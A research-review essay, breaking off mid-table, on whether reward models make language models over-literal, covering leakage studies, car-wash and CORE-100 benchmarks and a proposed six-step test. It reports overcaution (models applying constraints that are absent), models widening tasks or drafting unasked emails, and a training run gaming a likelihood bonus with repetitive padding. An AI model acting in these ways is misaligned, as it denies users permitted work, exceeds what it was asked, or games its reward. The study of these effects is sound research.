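The study's second experiment gives a clearer view of the base models. It used places and activities that people associate with one gender, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store. After the sentence "Someone walked past a cosmetics store", the researchers measured the next-token probabilities of female words such as "she" and male words such as "he". They compared the odds with those after a neutral sentence about walking down the street.

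On average, mentioning the place or activity nearly doubled the odds of the stereotyped gender in the four base models (a shift of 0.66 in the log odds). When the person shopped at the store or took part in the activity, the shift was only slightly larger, at 0.81. The neutral sentences were an imperfect match, since even places with no gender association moved the odds a little towards "she". Still, no reward model had scored these models' outputs, so the influence of a word that merely happens to be in the prompt comes from pretraining, and tuning can only add to it or reduce it.

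### Secret words that shaped a story

Leakage can persist even when the prompt tells the model to keep a word out. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained the secret word, but when the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about someone who finds a slender stringed instrument and draws a bow across it.

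To measure subtler traces, they showed a model two stories with different secrets and asked which one went with a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a second version, they told the model writing the stories to avoid every theme, image and word that a reader might associate with the secret. The table shows how well each model did on its own stories.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations |
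|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

The figures in the last column are mostly far below 50%, which shows the word's influence as clearly as figures far above 50% would. When Opus had to avoid "patience", it wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and then drives too fast. The word still determined what the story was about, because Opus wrote about its opposite. The story therefore looks less like "patience" than an unrelated story would, and the guesser picks the wrong one.

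The weaker instruction had some effect. Without a request for secrecy, the guesser was right 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five models in the main analysis. Asking for secrecy lowered this by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, but left Opus at 78%. GPT-5.4 fell from 99% to 42%. Other models could not reliably guess the secrets from GPT-5.4's stories either, with Opus right 43% of the time and DeepSeek 50%. At least one heavily tuned model can therefore come close to ignoring a conspicuous word when the user asks.

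The experiment tested only finished models, so it can't show what tuning contributed, but it does point to model size as another cause. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 59%, and the two larger ones 83% to 84%. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models keep track of the prompt better over a long text and can write a wider variety of stories, so a faint influence is enough to change which story they write. Someone comparing an old model with a new one could easily mistake this effect for the result of tuning.

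How much freedom the task allows also matters. Short jokes revealed nothing about the secrets, because the models told much the same joke every time. For 11 of the 15 secrets, Opus told the joke about atoms making up everything. A story leaves many choices open, such as the setting and the hero's job, and a word in the prompt can influence each of them. Dana's farewell poem would leave a model similar freedom.

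### Two readings of the same idiom

GPT-4o can presumably interpret "cold feet" as a loss of nerve, yet it wrote about an ankle. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to an idiom's literal meaning inside smaller models as they process it. The study used 245 idioms that also make sense literally, in unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". The next word is likely to be "old" or "sick" if the model takes the phrase to mean dying, while "angry" is more likely if it takes the phrase literally.

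They then disabled one part of the model at a time, by replacing its activity with its average over many sentences, and measured how the probabilities changed. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first few layers mattered most. Disabling the attention in one early layer lowered the total probability of the figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of the literal ones by 0.16. These layers seem to retrieve the idiom's figurative meaning and suppress the literal one.

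But the literal meaning doesn't disappear. Oh and colleagues traced two routes from the idiom to the model's prediction. One runs through the word just after the idiom ("because" in the example) and mostly carries the figurative meaning. The other goes straight to the end of the sentence and favours the literal meaning. A sentence before the idiom can shift the balance between the two meanings, starting in the earliest layers. For example, if the text has just mentioned a vending machine that swallowed coins, the early layers retrieve less of the figurative meaning.

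A model can therefore give an over-literal answer even if it knows the idiom and tuning hasn't erased it. Both meanings are available, and a modest change in their balance could bring the rock back into Dana's poem. Tuning might shift the balance in either direction. The study shows where such a shift could happen, but it examined only pretrained models, so it doesn't show whether later training causes one.

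### Models that take instructions literally

Language model makers discuss literalness mainly as advice to developers. In its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic wrote that it had trained them for "more precise instruction following", and that customers who missed the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier models might have to ask for it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.7 "takes the instructions literally". Its successor interprets prompts "literally and explicitly, particularly at lower effort levels", according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*.

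OpenAI describes its GPT-5.5 model in much the same words, writing in *Using GPT-5.5* that the model interprets prompts "in a literal and thorough manner".

For many developers, this literalness is an improvement. A model that infers unstated wishes may infer different ones from one document to the next. Literal models are also easier to correct, because an unwanted result usually has a visible cause in the prompt.

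The drawback is that the model no longer makes up for careless wording. Anthropic gives the example of a code-review prompt that includes "only report high-severity issues" or "don't nitpick". Opus 4.8 may investigate the code as thoroughly as an earlier model and find the same bugs, but then leave out the ones it considers minor. A larger share of its reports are real bugs, but it can report fewer of the bugs that exist. It is debatable whether this misses the developer's intent. The prompt did ask for it, but perhaps the developer wrote "don't nitpick" to restrain a model that followed such instructions only partly, and never wanted them followed fully.

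### Capital letters and other emphasis

Emphatic words fit the hypothesis more closely, because they stand out whatever they refer to. Developers used to write instructions such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...", because older models tended not to use their tools when they should. Anthropic warns that the same wording can make Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use the tool too often, and that a plain "Use this tool when..." works better. OpenAI advises developers to keep "ALWAYS", "NEVER", "must" and "only" for rules that have no exceptions. For matters of judgement, such as when to search the web, it recommends describing how to decide.

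This can be called over-literalness only with qualification, because a developer who writes "CRITICAL" in capitals is asking for extra weight, and the newer models give it. But a colleague reading the same instruction would allow for the writer's habit of overemphasis, and these models evidently do so less.

Anthropic also suggests giving the reason for an instruction. In its example, "NEVER use ellipses" works less well than explaining that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. A model given the reason can apply it to cases the rule doesn't mention, such as other symbols that are hard to pronounce.

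Even features of the prompt that nobody meant as instructions can affect the answer. Anthropic notes that a prompt full of formatting marks tends to produce a response full of them, and that removing them from the prompt can reduce them in the response. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than its predecessors but can also be more sensitive to guidance in files it can access. An unclear line in one of those files may cause it to stop work early, so OpenAI strongly recommends checking them.

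### The newest models

The guides describe a less regular pattern than the steady increase in literalness from release to release that would be expected if more tuning always made models more literal. Anthropic's overview of its current models lists literal instruction following as a trait of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but not of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Fable 5.2. However, the overview mostly lists changes from one model to the next, so it might omit a trait that stayed the same.

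Warnings about the opposite fault are more direct evidence of a change. Anthropic cautions that Opus 5 may widen a task, add unrequested steps or apply its own judgement about what the task should be. Fable 5 occasionally drafts an email the user didn't ask for, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*. The model also does better work when the prompt explains what the result is for, and instructions written for older models can be so prescriptive that they worsen its output.

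OpenAI's recent models seem more inclined to check than to guess. GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask a question where earlier models would have made an assumption. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, and it doesn't list literalness among the model's traits. A model that asks whether Dana's card should include an actual rock has at least detected both readings.

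None of these guides and announcements links literalness to a scorer or a particular stage of training. The closest is Anthropic's statement that it trained Claude for precise instruction following, which could describe training against a verifier, supervised fine-tuning on examples of precise obedience, or deliberately rewarding raters' preference for such obedience. The guides also don't report how often a model reads something too literally, so they can't show how large the changes were.

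### Understanding what the user left unsaid

Literal obedience and poor understanding can occur separately in a model. In the same month that Anthropic called Opus 4.7 literal, it also reported in *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) that the model "handles ambiguity better than Opus 4.6". The two statements are compatible because a model may follow the stated instructions to the letter and still make better decisions about whatever they leave open.

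*Implicature* is what a speaker conveys without stating it. When a user asks "can you suggest some changes?", the words are a question about ability, but the implicature is a request. If preference tuning made models over-literal in general, they should get worse at understanding implicature from the base version through supervised fine-tuning to preference tuning. If they improve at each stage instead, this general claim is wrong, even if the same models also leak more.

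There are good reasons to expect tuning to bring some improvement. A base model has to learn from tuning that a question calls for an answer. Kwon's classifier could also use the internal activity of two base models to identify what a user wanted, so later training can build on information the models already contain.

The makers' advice also suggests that today's models can draw such inferences but have difficulty judging when to act on them. OpenAI offers developers a short prompt that instructs GPT-6 Astra to treat "can you..." and "help me..." as requests to do the work. Anthropic offers one with the opposite aim, which instructs Fable 5 to give an assessment when a user is describing a problem or thinking out loud, and not to fix anything until the user asks. A few sentences could hardly change these habits if the models could not recognise an indirect request.

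The link between literalness and effort in Opus 4.8 also fits this. The effort setting changes how much the model reasons before it answers, but not its training. If the model is more literal when it reasons less, then part of its literalness comes from acting on an instruction's wording before working out its purpose. Tuning could still have made the literal reading the default, but more reasoning apparently corrects some of that literalness.

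## How to test whether tuning causes over-literalness

Researchers can't tell what tuning did from a tuned model's literal answer alone, as the effect of the effort setting on Claude Opus 4.8 illustrates. They need to measure over-literalness separately from other mistakes, then compare models that differ only in the scorer used to tune them. Accuracy on trick questions isn't a suitable measure, because a model can become more accurate on them without getting any better at working out what people want.

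### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and all four recommended walking. Wunderlich put the question to 53 models ten times each (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). Five models chose driving every time, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who had to pick "drive" or "walk" with no further context, 71.5% chose driving.

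A correct answer doesn't show that a model has taken the car into account. When Wunderlich first tried each model once, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later trials, it gave the same argument but chose walking every time.

*The Model Says Walk* points out that a benchmark containing only questions like the original, where driving is correct, can't distinguish a model that understands the errand from one that always recommends driving. Suppose the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card instead. The car can stay at home, so walking is the better choice. A model that always recommends driving would get this question wrong despite getting the original right.

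The same weakness affects tests of possible fixes. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the question from 0 to 17 out of 20 by telling it to set out the situation, task, action and result. Driving was the right answer in every trial, so the score alone can't rule out that the instruction just made the model more likely to choose driving. The written answers suggest that the instruction did more than that, because the model described the task mainly in terms of the car in all 17 successes and in terms of the person in the three failures.

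The fix also worked much less well inside a longer prompt. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), found that the newer Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with this instruction alone. With the same instruction inside the long prompt of an interview-coaching app, it answered correctly in 0 or 6 of 20 trials, depending on the user profile in the prompt. One answer began "Short answer: Walk." and then explained that the car had to be at the car wash.

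### What happens as the distance grows

*The Model Says Walk* gets round the ambiguity by varying the distance. The researchers gave seven open models the car-wash question at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and measured

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive s favours walking, and a negative s favours driving. s was also measured for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should decide the answer. If the need to bring the car decided the answer for the car wash, s would be negative there at every distance.

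Instead, the car-wash curve fell with distance much as the coffee curve did (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97), but it was lower. At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B had an s of 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. It began to prefer driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The errand did affect the answer, but not enough to outweigh the preference for walking short distances.

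GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to choose driving in the original test, but its curve had the same shape as the others, a similarity that accuracy alone would have hidden. It only weakly preferred walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away (0.9), so an average shift of 2.5 was enough to make it favour driving.

Other cues don't always determine a model's choice. When the researchers varied the price of a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, the curves again had similar shapes, but five of the six models chose correctly at every price. The price still influenced those five models, so tuning could make a model more sensitive to conspicuous details for some time before its accuracy changed.

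### CORE-100 and selectivity

The *Heuristic Override Benchmark* (HOB) measures how widespread the problem is, using 500 prompts that combine a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with an unstated constraint. When the constraint applied, 14 models were right 84.2% of the time on average, but only 61.5% of the time when the constraint was that something had to be at the destination, like the car. In 19 scenarios where the researchers varied the strength of the cue, accuracy was 70.0% with a strong cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one, which is good evidence that salience itself affects accuracy.

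HOB also contains versions without the constraint, but they differ from the originals by about ten words on average, and any of those words could change the answer. The researchers therefore built *CORE-100*, a set of 100 scenarios in which a tiny edit decides whether the constraint applies. One scenario involves a couch, which is too heavy to carry even a short way. Changing only "couch" to "lamp" removes the difficulty. Five people judged each version. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of them agreed on the better action and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed.

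*Selectivity* measures whether the answer changes when it should:

S = pA − pR

Here pA is the share of answers that choose the action the constraint calls for when the constraint applies, and pR is the share that choose the same action after the edit removes the constraint. A perfect model has a selectivity of 1. A model that always chooses the cautious action has a selectivity of 0, because its pA and pR are both 1.

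| | pA | pR | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

The human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. Of the ten models they tested, only DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the human figure. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on ordinary accuracy (pA) but fourth on selectivity.

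A model's selectivity can fall because it overlooks a constraint and follows the conspicuous cue, as the hypothesis predicts. It can also fall because the model applies a constraint that isn't there and resists a cue it should have followed, which is overcaution rather than over-literalness. All ten models were overcautious more often than they overlooked the constraint. But in car-wash scenarios, when something had to be at the destination, the models chose correctly in only 73% of answers, compared with 92% or more for every other type. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47%.

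CORE-100 also tests whether adding words affects accuracy regardless of their content. One version of the couch prompt adds that the couch is "far too heavy to carry", and another adds a clause of similar length about its light gray cover. Irrelevant clauses like the one about the cover changed each model's accuracy by at most about 0.02. Stating the constraint raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 0.16 compared with the irrelevant clause, so the gain came from the clause's content.

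### Prompt fixes under paired scoring

The researchers then tried three prompts that might help: think step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, or break the goal into steps. Of the 12 comparisons across four models, only one showed a reliable gain in selectivity, with breaking the goal into steps raising DeepSeek R1's score by 0.041.

On HOB, listing the conditions raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, it lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by 0.044, because the model applied more constraints that weren't there. Llama 4 Scout also improved on HOB overall, but its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on the prompts that listing the conditions was supposed to help with. The two benchmarks also differ in format and grading, so paired scoring may not explain the whole difference in results.

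A fourth prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most salient thing in the question was missing, had a larger effect. DeepSeek R1's accuracy hardly changed when the constraint applied, but its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Without the edited prompts, an evaluation would have shown almost no harm.

Wu and colleagues studied similar failures with *SaliTrap*, their test of salience bias. In one type of question, somebody plans to use an unsuitable tool, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water, and the prompt includes numbers that could be used in a calculation. Models failed more often when a question contained more numbers, which is consistent with salience bias. HOB isolates the effect of a cue better, though, because it varies one cue within the same scenario.

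Every question in SaliTrap contains a trap, so a model that objected to every plan would get a perfect score. Wu and colleagues report large improvements from telling models to check whether a task is feasible, but without matched questions about feasible plans, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from better judgement rather than a greater readiness to object.

Neither study compares a model before and after tuning, so they can supply the measure but not the cause.

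### Following a cue through the stages of training

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tracked a related tendency through training. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a *cue*, which is text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it, such as "I think the answer is B" or an irrelevant fact about option B. They measured how much the cue raised the probability of the wrong option in saved versions of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. The cue's effect grew between DPO and the final stage of reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 tests.

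This is some of the best evidence that late training can make a model more responsive to text it should discount. But there was no second run with a different reward, so we can't tell whether anything in the reward caused the change. Almost any kind of training might have the same effect. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues, and it followed cues in chat format at least as often as a model that had gone through the full supervised fine-tuning.

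The test format can also create a false effect. In chat format, tuning seemed to make four of six models abandon more correct answers. In plain text, which base and tuned models can both handle, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. Most of the base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon.

Differences between Meta's base and tuned models, like those in the study of semantic leakage, could also come from supervised fine-tuning rather than preference tuning. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) gives safety filtering and formatting as two other possible explanations.

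### A proposed test

The six-step test proposed below combines methods from these studies and several others. Researchers have used the methods separately, but apparently nobody has combined them to study over-literalness. The first two steps need no training, so a team could find out that a scorer is harmless before doing the rest.

**Step 1: audit the scorer.** The audit needs outputs in which realising the word and meeting the intent vary independently. For Dana's retirement, there are four kinds of card:

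| | Intent met | Intent missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Rock shown** | A warm card with a small rock in the corner | A boulder with Dana's name on it |
| **No rock** | A warm card | A blank card with her name |

The difference in score between the two warm cards is how much the scorer adds for the rock. Comparing the scores of the plain warm card and the boulder card shows which one the scorer would reward more in training. The cards should be equally polished, since differences in quality could otherwise affect the scores.

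The same four cards can then go through the scorer with a second prompt, "a retirement card for Dana, who has been the rock collector of our team". The added word "collector" makes a rock appropriate, so a scorer that accounts for meaning should give a much larger bonus for the rock here than under the original prompt. If the bonus is the same under both prompts, the scorer is responding to the word "rock" regardless of how it is used.

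*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a similar procedure for text. It adds a suspected behaviour to the lower-scoring response, removes it from the higher-scoring one and rescores both with the same reward model. If adding a geology pun raises the score of one farewell poem and removing the pun lowers the score of another, the reward model probably rewards the pun. *DynaCF* (2026) also counts how often a rewrite that preserves the content reverses the reward model's preference. Reversals matter especially for GRPO, which can turn a tiny lead in score into a full-sized advantage.

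**Step 2: select the best of several outputs.** The untuned model produces many outputs for each prompt, and the suspect scorer is used to select the highest-scoring one from groups of 1, 4, 16 and 64. If the scorer gives literal outputs higher scores, they should make up a growing share of the selected outputs as the groups get larger. This test takes little compute. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, generated 258,048 images in about 100 hours of high-end GPU time.

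Selecting among an untuned model's outputs reproduces only some of the effects of tuning. Bhatnagar compared the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a public version tuned on GenEval's detector-based reward. Four-fifths of the prompts did not specify where objects should go. On these, the image a vision-language model picked from 16 untuned ones was about as good as a single tuned image. On prompts that did specify positions, a person looking through eight untuned images found a correct one for only 52% of prompts, while a single tuned image was correct for 92%.

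Training can make a very rare kind of output common. The tuned generator solved 20 prompts that the untuned one had failed in 128 attempts. Even with 1,024 attempts, the untuned one solved only half of them. Likewise, a boulder that appears on one card in a thousand would seldom show up in a group of 16, but long training might still make it common. For text, *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly reports that a reward model's accuracy is a good guide to how well it will select responses but is not enough to predict the results of reinforcement learning.

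**Step 3** is to train two copies of the same saved model in the same way on the same prompts, one with the suspect scorer and one with a control scorer. The control should give little or no credit for unwanted words but otherwise resemble the suspect scorer as closely as possible, including by improving the generator's drawing. Otherwise the model trained with the suspect scorer could show more unwanted rocks merely because its rocks had become easier to recognise. Some of the training prompts should contain figures of speech, so that the two scorers' scores can differ.

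*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) uses this design on a small scale to test the effect of a flaw in the training data rather than a biased scorer. In its multiple-choice questions, the correct option came from a real document and a language model had written the wrong ones, so a model could learn to recognise human writing and ignore the question. Xin trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B on the original questions and a control copy on questions with all the options rewritten, then measured the drop in accuracy that would indicate reliance on the difference in style. The drop was 0.021 for the first copy and 0.027 for the control, so there was no sign that the original data had taught the shortcut.

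A flaw that researchers can detect may therefore do no harm in training. But this is weak evidence that such flaws are generally harmless. The clue was faint, each copy trained only once, for 60 steps, and both scored close to chance, with accuracies of 0.19 to 0.30 on four-option questions.

The two copies should also be compared at the same KL divergence from their starting point, since one scorer may move its model farther than the other in the same number of steps. Best-of-n fits on the same scale. It leaves the model unchanged, but, as Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, one can still measure how far its outputs have moved from the original distribution. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper limit:

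KL ≤ log n − 1 + 1/n

With natural logarithms, the limit is 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Increasing n therefore moves the outputs only slowly, so a reassuring result from best-of-16 is weak evidence about a training run that moves them much farther.

**Step 4 is to measure selectivity during training.** Selectivity is the share of outputs that act on a salient word when the person wants that, minus the share that act on it when the person doesn't. It has the same form as the negation sensitivity index. Leak-Rate is less suitable because its control prompts omit the word, so it doesn't compare wanted with unwanted uses.

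The researchers should take this measurement at several points in training, on kinds of instruction that the training prompts did not include. If training used figures of speech, the test could use negations, passing details such as a favourite colour, and errands like the trip to the car wash. New idioms alone would not be enough to test whether the effect transfers to other kinds of instruction. Each prompt should also have a version with an irrelevant clause, as in CORE-100, to check whether the trained model has become sensitive to any extra text.

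Measuring at several points in training also helps to interpret a lack of change. The cue's effect did not change during the final stage of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3's training, which used reinforcement learning. But Gupta and colleagues found that this stage changed the model's weights 45 times less than it changed those of the 8-billion-parameter model, so the result is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does to a large model.

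**Step 5** is to replace the word ("rock") and the goal ("retirement card") separately and measure how much each replacement changes the output. If tuning has made the model over-literal, replacing the word should change the output more than it did before tuning, and replacing the goal should change it less. Attention maps can't substitute for this step because a word can receive a lot of attention and still have little effect on the output.

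The choice of replacement can change the result considerably. For Qwen3.5-27B, *The Model Says Walk* found that the distance had 1.2 times as much effect as the errand with vague replacements, but 9.2 times as much with contradictory ones. One of the contradictory replacements put the car wash 100 kilometres away, which is far more extreme than changing the errand to buying a coffee. It is safer to use several replacements and compare the models on each.

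Moving the word can be as informative as removing it. The audit in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) takes labels attached to answer options, such as scores and ratings, and removes them, attaches them to the right answer, moves them to a wrong one or puts them on every option. This can expose a model that is accurate only because the label usually agrees with the answer. A similar test for Dana's card could drop the idiom and mention that her party is on Rock Street. If the card then showed a boulder, it would be hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the idiom.

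**The sixth step is to have people judge the outputs without knowing which model made them.** Raters should see the prompts and outputs in random order and say separately whether each output does what the writer wanted and whether it shows a rock. Bhatnagar's labellers did not know which model had made an image, and two of them agreed on 98 of 100 images.

That study shows why an automatic judge isn't enough. In the first check, people preferred the tuned generator to best-of-16 by 5.5 percentage points. The advantage was almost twice as large when measured with a detector similar to the training reward, but it disappeared when measured with a vision-language model similar to the one that had picked the images. In the proposed test, a judge that resembled the suspect scorer could share the bias the test is supposed to detect.

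Language model judges can also go wrong if they are told what a question is testing. When CORE-100 told a GPT-5.4 judge about each scenario's constraint, the judge rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to versions in which the constraint no longer applied. It agreed with CORE-100's program on all 480 answers in the test when it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response. Simple keyword matching is even worse. Jo's first scorer searched for "walk" and "drive" and treated any answer that discussed both as ambiguous, so every prompt scored 0%.

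### An invented result

Suppose the test produces these numbers for pictures of rocks. All of them are made up.

| Model | Rock shown when wanted | Rock shown when not wanted | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| After the suspect scorer | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| After the control scorer | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The effect of the suspect scorer, compared with the control, is 0.42 − 0.63 = −0.21. An ordinary benchmark, in which people want the objects they mention, would show only that accuracy had risen from 0.90 to 0.97, and the suspect scorer would look better than the control.

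You need the middle columns to interpret the last one. Selectivity would also be 0.42 if the model drew a rock for 72% of the people who wanted one and, as before, for 30% of those who didn't. That model would have become worse at following requests but not more literal, since the hypothesis predicts a rise in unwanted rocks.

Unwanted rocks can also increase for more than one reason. In the example, tuning on the suspect scorer multiplies the odds of a rock by about 3.6 when the person wants one and by about 2.9 when the person doesn't. By that measure, the model distinguishes the two prompts slightly better than before, but it is much more likely to draw rocks in general. This resembles the distance curves, where one influence shifted the whole curve without changing its shape. The result would still count as over-literalness, because the word now affects the drawing more than the instruction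 justifies. But it would suggest that tuning had made the model more likely to act on the word, rather than worse at understanding the idiom.

### How many prompts and how many runs

Results can vary because of the choice of prompts and because two training runs with the same settings produce slightly different models. Adding prompts reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts.

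CORE-100 used 100 scenarios, with seven answers to each version, and estimated GPT-5.4's selectivity with a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.70. Comparisons of two conditions on the same scenarios were more precise, with most margins of error between ±0.03 and ±0.07. A hundred pairs of prompts should therefore be enough to detect a change of 0.21 between two particular models. Testing transfer takes more pairs, because each kind of instruction needs its own estimate. CORE-100 has only 16 scenarios of the car-wash type, and the margin of error for selectivity on those was about ±0.1 even with ten models pooled.

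For training runs, the usual calculation is roughly

runs per scorer = 16 × (σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seed, and δ is the effect to be detected. The formula gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. Verma's handbook *What Broke & Why* sets σ at 0.05, which gives 16 runs per scorer for an effect of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. It warns against using the variation between prompts, or between versions saved during one run, in place of σ.

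Results vary between training runs much more in some experiments than in others. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs from the same starting model had success rates with a standard deviation of about 1 point. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how much a model's actions depended on its stated reasoning. Three runs with the same reward gave effects of 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, so a single run could have shown an effect in either direction. Runs with the same reward differed by more than the two rewards being compared did.

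The standard deviation of those three results is about 0.09. With that much variation, detecting an effect of 0.21 would take about three runs per scorer, and detecting an effect of 0.05 would take more than 50. A modest project could therefore detect a large effect but may not be able to detect a small one. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so a few extra runs would be wise.

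*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) suggests starting by training one recipe several times with different seeds to see how much the results vary. In that project, the variance between runs was about twice the variance from sampling test questions. Repeating the control run would provide the same baseline here. The researchers should also choose the prompts, the saved versions of the model and the main comparison before they see any results, or they may report whichever version looks most literal.

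### Results that would count against each link

The scorer link fails for a scorer if the audit shows that it gives no bonus for an unwanted rock and reliably scores the warm card above the boulder card. In that case, unwanted rocks should not become more common in step 2 as the scorer chooses from larger groups. Other scorers could still have the bias, so each needs its own audit.

The policy link fails in a given setting if the audit finds a clear bias but the models trained on the two scorers draw unwanted rocks equally often at the same KL divergence. The researchers should decide beforehand what counts as equal, for example that the confidence interval for the difference in rates lies entirely within 0.05 of zero. A nonsignificant difference after one short run would not show that the rates are equal. They should also confirm that the starting model sometimes draws a boulder, since otherwise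 the result can't be extended to a model that does.

Both models could also become more literal than their starting point by the same amount. That would be evidence that something in the training encourages over-literalness, but also evidence against the scorer's bias as the cause. The 200 examples without cues in Gupta and colleagues' experiment make this a realistic possibility.

The transfer link fails if the suspect scorer makes the model more literal about figures of speech like those in training, but selectivity for negations, passing details and errands matches the control. Over-literalness might also spread to only some of these. For example, a model could start drawing objects that the prompt rules out but still recommend driving to the car wash.

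## Changing the reward so that intent counts

If the test in the last section showed that a reward makes a model over-literal, developers could add a judgement of the whole request to the reward. That judgement can come from a preference model, the starting model's own probabilities, a language model judge or rules learned from people's choices. Interaction distillation, Pref-GRPO's win rates and ArtifactReward also change how models are scored, but none adds a separate check of what the person meant. Developers could also leave the reward unchanged and rewrite the prompt instead.

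### A bonus from a preference model

After training against a verifier alone had cut Tülu 3's score on general requests by more than a third, Pyatkin and colleagues added the score of an ordinary reward model trained on preferences. The final reward combines the verifier's score V with the reward model's score S:

| Verifier's score | Reward model's score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| V > 0 | S > 7 | V + 1 |
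| V > 0 | S ≤ 7 | V − 0.5 |
| V = 0 | any | V |

They chose 7 because it is close to the reward model's average score over a large set of responses.

In the earlier example of eight farewell messages for Dana, V is 1 for the bare list of words and 0.5 for each thoughtful message. If the thoughtful messages score above 7 and the list does not, each message gets a final reward of 1.5 and the list gets 0.5, so training now favours the messages. But a good message that meets none of the constraints gets 0, which is still less than the list gets.

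| Test | Before | Verifier only | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |

The mixed reward recovered most of the loss on general requests. Pyatkin and colleagues say that it lowered instruction following only slightly. That is a better description of the IFEval result than of the IFBench result, where less than a quarter of the gain from the verifier remained. The reward may not explain the whole difference, because the mixed run also used 8 responses per prompt instead of their standard 16.

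A score far above 7 brings no more reward than a score just above 7, which limits how much the model can gain by exploiting the reward model. The model can still learn whatever gets a response past the threshold, such as extra length. Reward models also learn only the gaps between responses to the same prompt, so a fixed threshold of 7 could be easy to reach on one prompt and almost impossible on another. If all the responses to a prompt fall on the same side of the threshold, those that meet any constraint get the same adjustment, and quality doesn't affect how they rank.

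### CALIF and the range of normal answers

Yoon and colleagues use no second judge. They had traced the loss of quality to a missing term, the probability of the response given the request without its constraints. The obvious remedy is to reward that probability, using ℓ, the average log-probability per token under the starting model:

bonus = 0.1 × exp(ℓ)

This produced repetition, because text that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Suppose a 100-token answer averages −1.5 per token, and the model then adds 900 tokens of repeated phrases that average −0.1. The average for the whole response rises to −0.24, and the bonus more than triples. In the experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, responses grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and the share of two-token sequences that were distinct fell from 0.713 to 0.177.

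*CALIF*, their solution, rewards a normal probability instead of a high one. Before training, the starting model answers each request twice, once with the constraints and once without. The researchers score both answers given the request alone, which yields a lower bound ℓ₀ from the first and an upper bound ℓ₁ from the second. The reward then depends on where a new response falls:

| Likelihood of the response | Reward |
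|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | V |
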